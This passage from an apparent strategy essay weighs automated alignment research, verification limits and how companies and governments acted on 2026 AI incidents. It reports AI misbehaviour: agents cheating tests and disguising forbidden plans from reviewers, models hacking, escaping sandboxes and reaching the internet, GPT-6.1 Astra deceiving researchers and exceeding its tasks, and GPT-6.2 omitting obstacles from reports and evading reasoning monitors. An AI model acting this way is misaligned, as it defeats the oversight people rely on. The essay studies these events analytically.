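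The rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26 per cent figure, if Anthropic used the same method for both months. But the index provides little information about choosing what to study. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that in June Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue.

### Research that a machine can score

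AI does best when a computer can score each attempt. In an Anthropic project in April, agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one supervising it. The agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap for about $18,000, while two people closed 23 per cent in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, picked ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

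An agent read a survey of earlier work and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and one additional benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The top method for each failure also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best solution scored 65 per cent on an audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment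 training.

Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and on three of the seven failures no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

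At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost at most $960 in model use over 48 hours, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. The $960 does not include the graphics processors.

Nesov argued that unfinished human research would be valuable as directions for later AI researchers. Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea with 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that didn't, and the two sets performed about equally well. This is evidence against leaving half-developed methods for AI to finish, at least when the goal is clear. But in these runs, people had already set the goal by choosing the failures and checking the benchmarks. The choice of what to measure mattered a great deal, since the agents' results didn't generalise when they worked towards a single benchmark instead of several.

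### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that no answer was available online. One concerned controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and rented graphics processors. The papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

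They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering was good. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without help, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected errors the agents couldn't resolve.

Most of the failures were errors of judgment. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five, and neither agent used half of its budget. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented the negative results as findings.

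AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and gave too much weight to the one reviewing tool that recommended acceptance. This suggests that AI may be better at criticising research than at doing it, which would make checking easier. But both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise good work or just reject everything.

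Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures. Companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more papers with some of them.

The agents in both experiments ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in model can't explain why Chen's agents succeeded and Kirgis's failed. The most likely explanation is that Chen's agents got a score after every attempt, while Kirgis's had to judge for themselves whether an idea was good.

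### Why strategy may lag

Reliable checks make AI research easier to trust, as in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so readers can trust those results without trusting the model. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

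Nobody can run a check like that on the claim that legislators will act in time. A forecast can be scored only after its date passes, and by then the foundation has already chosen its programme. One outcome is also a poor test of a 60 per cent forecast.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Their examples from safety research include deciding what a laboratory result implies about a deployed system, combining studies that share assumptions, and choosing which research to pursue. AI strategy consists largely of tasks like these.

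Some researchers expect people to miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive are the ones reviewers tend to overlook. AI systems also make mistakes that people don't, which a reviewer may not think to look for. There are already some signs of the problem. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time.

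Chen and colleagues also found cheating in their experiment, flagging 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In most of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. Only the lucky resubmissions worked, because the scoring program was hard to fool, whereas an agent writing a strategy paper would just have to persuade people.

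Shared errors are a further problem. Suppose the foundation asks five AI systems which world it is in, and each is right four times in five. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time and its answer is worth 27. If all five make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time and its answer is worth 14. The foundation would probably be more confident in the second case, because the five would always agree.

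Bowkis and colleagues point out that whole sciences have been wrong for long periods. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Physicists can correct such mistakes because they can test their claims repeatedly, but a government that bases an AI treaty on bad advice may not get a second attempt.

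The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was more hopeful in two essays from 2025. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* he distinguishes empirical research, whose results people can test, from conceptual research, which they judge mainly by argument. He expects empirical research to be easier to automate safely, and thinks the automated work could then help people with conceptual research. *AI for AI Safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to help a great deal with safety but can't yet overpower humanity. Strategy research is mostly conceptual, so on this view AI would learn to do it late in that period, with less time left to use the answers.

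Direct evidence about strategy is scarce. Nearly all the evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues survey are of machine learning, and none tests advice on policy. Their method would be easy to adapt, since researchers with an unpublished policy report could give its question to an agent and grade the answer. The grade would measure whether experts found the answer convincing, not whether it was right.

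Short-range forecasts would be a better test of accuracy. The foundation could ask several AI systems which of the AI bills now before legislatures will get a committee hearing within six months. By checking the forecasts for 50 or 100 bills against what happened, it would soon know roughly how far to trust the systems on a similar question about its own campaign.

### What an unreliable answer is worth

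An AI answer can replace part of a study's value. The next table applies this to the foundation, assuming the AI answer arrives in time and the foundation knows how reliable it is. The last column shows r, which measures how much of a perfect study's value the AI answer makes redundant.

| How often the AI answer is right | Value of the AI answer | What a perfect study would still add | Share made redundant |
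|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 32 | 0% |
| 70% | 4 | 28 | 14% |
| 80% | 14 | 18 | 43% |
| 90% | 23 | 9 | 71% |
| 99% | 31 | 1 | 97% |

The help may also arrive too late, which lowers these shares further. With the waiting times used earlier for the case for punting, it arrives before the decision point about 38 per cent of the time. If the answer is then right four times in five, r is about 0.16. If AI help always settled the question when it arrived, r would be 0.38.

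The foundation probably won't know how reliable the AI's answer is and, as with a quick study, blindly following a poor answer can be worse than having no advice. A small human study that checks the AI's work may therefore be worth more than a large one that doesn't use it.

### How fast the capacity grows

Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob guessed that strategic research capacity would grow a hundredfold by early 2031. OpenAI's records suggest that raw AI labour could grow that much well before then. Until June, the company's agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

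If the two were equal at the start of June and the ratio kept growing at that pace, it would reach 100 in about April 2027. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, and a shortage of computing power could slow the growth long before then. Eight hours of an agent's running time may also achieve much less than a researcher's day, especially on questions that require judgment.

People's ability to check AI research will grow more slowly than AI's ability to produce it. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. Suppose checking takes a tenth of the time needed for a strategy paper, and AI makes everything else 100 times faster. A paper that used to take a year would then take about 40 days, and researchers would produce about nine times as many papers. If checking sped up equally, a paper would take about four days and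 they would produce 100 times as many.

Slow checking weakens the case for punting. With the same diminishing returns as before, research done today would keep about a ninth of its value, compared with a hundredth if checking were instant. AI reviewers could remove part of the limit on checking once somebody has shown that they can tell good strategy work from bad.

Companies already leave most of the checking to machines. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. The system looks for dangerous behaviour, which is probably easier to recognise than a weak argument about treaties.

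### Who gets the systems, and when

So far, outsiders have not waited long for general-use models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited group of organisations on the first day and for paying ChatGPT users and software developers within days. But OpenAI was already running training experiments on Astra-class models in July, about six weeks before the launch. The model that wrote the mathematics manuscripts was still unreleased when OpenAI published them.

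A six-week gap matters little to a foundation whose decision is probably years away. It matters more to an outside group that wants to influence what a company does with the new model, because the company's staff could have finished their own analysis before the group started. The gap would also grow if companies kept their best research systems to themselves. Their staff would then have the answers first and a commercial interest in which ones they published.

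Companies may also choose not to spend much AI labour on these questions. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the computing power for AI-driven research. IT之家 notes Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing power than training new models, so these shares don't show how much effort the company puts into it. But they suggest that a company could take a long time to assign an agent to a strategy question that nobody inside finds urgent.

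Smaller groups could be priced out. By mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is at least $150,000 a person at the median and $1.75 million in the top tenth. A strategy group of ten would need about $1.5 million a year to match the median, a large sum for a small non-profit.

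Strategy research probably needs much less than this, because it involves few experiments. Kirgis's agents used less than $1,500 of model time on each question. At that price, the foundation could give its question about legislators to several AI systems today and ask people who know the legislature to look for mistakes. Repeating this with each new generation of models would show whether the answers were becoming reliable enough to justify postponing a larger study.

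## Whether evidence changes what decision-makers do

An answer from researchers or AI systems helps only if someone acts on it. The foundation controls its own grants, so it can raise q, the chance that an answer changes the decision, by promising in advance to follow a good study. It has far less influence over a company that wants to release a model or a government that doesn't want to regulate. Companies and governments received plenty of unwelcome evidence about AI in 2026, and their responses are the best available guide to q.

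### Seven decisions

| Evidence | When it arrived | Decision | Would the decision have differed without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 20 July | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | Almost certainly |
| Break-ins by Claude, found in old test records | Late July | Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests for several weeks | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI's tests of Astra's hacking ability | Early August | OpenAI restricted work on Astra from 7 August | Almost certainly |
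| An OpenAI research model's access to the internet | 20 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | By late September | OpenAI dropped the planned October release | Probably |
| The summer's incidents | From 21 July | The White House and six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September | Probably |
| The summer's incidents | From 21 July | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated AI companies | Unclear |

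The last column is guesswork, but the guesses are fairly safe for the first four decisions, because companies don't interrupt their most valuable work for no reason.

In the first five cases, the company that acted had found the evidence in its own systems or tests, so it could move quickly without having to persuade anyone outside. OpenAI announced the restrictions on Astra the day after it concluded that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. The White House accord came 70 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

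### What the pauses stopped

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes OpenAI's slowdown to the attack and to early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The two-week pause covered only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the newest models meant for release. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

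The restrictions of 7 August moved work around more than they reduced it. In the following week, Astra-class models used 59 per cent less computing power in the training work OpenAI analysed. Researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. That result makes sense if the worry is one dangerous model, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped the evidence had slowed AI progress in general.

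The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed what they found, cut its models off from the internet and resumed training on 1 October.

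That exercise was a quick study tied to OpenAI's decision about when it was safe to restart. Outside researchers had some effect too. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

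OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack also led Anthropic to search its own test records, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains. Anthropic published what it found nine days after the disclosure, then stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August it had restarted them, with a filter that blocks escape attempts and new rules for the organisations that run the tests.

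Besides repairing its tests, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of its training exercises for problems, such as letting a model earn rewards without doing the task (Dey, *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*). It paused some of the riskier exercises for several weeks, and a few were still on hold when it announced this. The company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). So the evidence changed a position Anthropic had taken publicly, though the pause lasted weeks and affected only part of its training.

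### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a study changing a decision, because OpenAI already had a plan and the evidence came from tests. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done.

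The delay was short. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a new Astra, depending on when in October the earlier model would have come out.

It isn't clear how far the new version fixed the problem. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is about level with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, on most alignment tests. However, the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work, which resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 could still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1, since the comparison is with GPT-6. But OpenAI released a model with an unwelcome test result, so OpenAI's q is not 1 even for its own evidence.

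GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test could pass and still be dangerous. If that happens, alignment tests will be less useful even to a company that acts on every bad result.

OpenAI's motives are hard to separate. Fierce competition with Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, gave it a reason to release quickly. But it was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and another scandal could have frightened investors. Customers also don't want an assistant that exceeds its permissions, so OpenAI might have stopped GPT-6.1 to protect quality, without any concern for safety. Tests that reveal a danger nobody would pay to avoid would probably have a lower q.

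### When someone else has to act

The US government had to decide what to do about evidence that came mostly from the companies it might regulate. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine advanced models before release, apparently because of the risk of hacking. The September accord relied on what he called "self-policing", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) recounts. The government's approach became lighter even though much more evidence of danger had appeared in the meantime.

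The signatories agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire external auditors and have board committees review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the vice president praising cooperation with AI companies in place of regulation. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed that day never to "stifle" AI.

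The accord has since become more specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to have an external auditor and an internal team by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first board reviews by then. If they meet the December deadline, the auditors will be in place 163 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The White House was considering in September whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but the dates agreed in December are still voluntary.

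The FTC's investigation looks like a firmer response, and Baker Botts links growing pressure from federal agencies to the summer's breaches. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. If so, the attack may have strengthened the investigation but can't have started it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. An official who suspects this will discount evidence from the companies, even when it is accurate.

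In Europe, regulators were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of August.

A government can take evidence into account and still do nothing. At the December meeting, officials repeated their assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography pose no immediate and widespread threat. If that is correct, leaving policy alone was reasonable. The summer's incidents are harder to dismiss, but people who accept all the facts still disagree about whether the incidents justified a law.

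### Studies or incidents

Incidents prompted at least four of the seven decisions, and OpenAI's own tests prompted two. No published study by outsiders clearly prompted any of the seven, although Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met five days after METR suggested that Anthropic's models might have crossed it. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, and both METR and Redwood had unusual access to OpenAI. Outside research has probably had the most effect when the researchers had access to the company and the remedy was manageable.

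Incidents may also have made companies more willing to act on tests. OpenAI restricted Astra because of a suspicion less than three weeks after it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nobody can tell whether an equally worrying test result would have led the company to do the same in June, when it had less reason to expect trouble.

Publicity is another complication, because Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public and journalists and politicians were watching while OpenAI decided what to do. OpenAI also publicised the slowdown in its global affairs newsletter, in an item titled *Pacing our model development*. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that Sam Altman presented the pause as proof that the company keeps its promises.

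Companies have more reason to publicise the evidence they act on than the evidence they ignore. Suppose a company acts on 30 per cent of its unwelcome findings, and the public hears about 80 per cent of the findings it acts on but only 20 per cent of those it ignores. Outsiders would see it acting in 63 per cent of the cases they knew about, more than twice the true rate. The record of 2026 therefore probably makes companies look more responsive than they are.

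Competition limits what a company will do alone. Altman called for shared safety standards when he announced the August pause. In a September essay published by OpenAI, the writer promised the company would hold back scaling on its own if needed, but argued that broader interventions were required. Every pause in the table ended within weeks. None of these cases shows whether a company would stop for a year while its rivals continued, so a q estimated from them applies only to small and temporary measures.

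### When to work on q instead

The foundation's numbers show when it is better to make decision-makers more likely to act on evidence than to improve the evidence. The next table gives the expected gain from a study for different chances that the decision-maker follows unwelcome findings. It assumes that this chance does not depend on the study's reliability, that the answer arrives in time, and that events would not have supplied the answer anyway.

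| How often the study is right | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.5 | −2.4 | −4.3 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 6.8 | 12.2 |
| 100% | 3.2 | 16.0 | 28.8 |

If the decision-maker acts on 10 per cent of unwelcome findings (q = 10 per cent), replacing a study that is right four times in five with a perfect one adds only 1.8. Persuading the decision-maker to act on half of those findings adds 5.4 with no improvement in the research. If q is already 90 per cent, perfecting the study adds 16.6 and persuasion can add little.

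Making decision-makers more responsive to evidence also increases the value of every study meant for them. Suppose a committee has ten equally useful studies to consider and a 10 per cent chance of acting on each. An eleventh study would increase the expected benefit by 10 per cent, and so would raising the chance of acting to 11 per cent. Nobody knows how much lobbying it would take to gain that one percentage point, but with so few advocates in AI governance, it could well take less work than another study.

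The first row of the table shows that making decision-makers more responsive to research does harm if the research is poor, so advocates should be reasonably sure the evidence is good before they push others to follow it.

The effect of advocacy also depends on what it asks for. A campaign for a particular law makes officials more likely to act on studies that support that law, and perhaps less likely to act on studies that count against it. A campaign for officials to respond publicly to an auditor's findings within a fixed time would raise q whatever the findings were. The foundation could reasonably fund both, but only the second reliably increases the value of later research.

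OpenAI has a rule of the second kind for its own staff. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Indecision therefore leads to a pause, whereas in most organisations it lets the work continue. Someone lobbying over the White House accord could ask for a similar rule that keeps a model unreleased until the board has dealt with a serious finding by the auditor.

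It also matters who receives the evidence. ETV Bharat mentions a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its central team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that specialists in hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to its head of safety. Outsiders can't tell from either account whether those people have the power to stop a release, and that power may affect q more than the quality of any test.

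### The case for better evidence

Many researchers would object that evidence is what makes decision-makers responsive. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, advocates had a real case to point to, and within ten weeks the heads of the leading companies signed promises at the White House. Anthropic looked for break-ins because OpenAI had reported one, without being lobbied to do so. On this view, q rises with the quality of the evidence, and money spent on advocacy without new findings would achieve little.

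The objection is partly right. Strong evidence raises q, and advocates who have none are easy to ignore. But most of the evidence that raised q in 2026 came from accidents, which a funder can't commission. By September, the main obstacle to regulation was the president's decision against it, and no longer a shortage of proof that agents sometimes escape.

Advocates lack evidence about remedies. The companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December, and somebody will have to decide what those auditors test, what they may publish and which findings should delay a release. A three-month study of how auditors in banking or aviation get companies to act on their findings would be ready by March. That is too late for the January standards, but the study could still influence their first revision, and an advocate could take it straight to the officials and board members who will write the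 rules.
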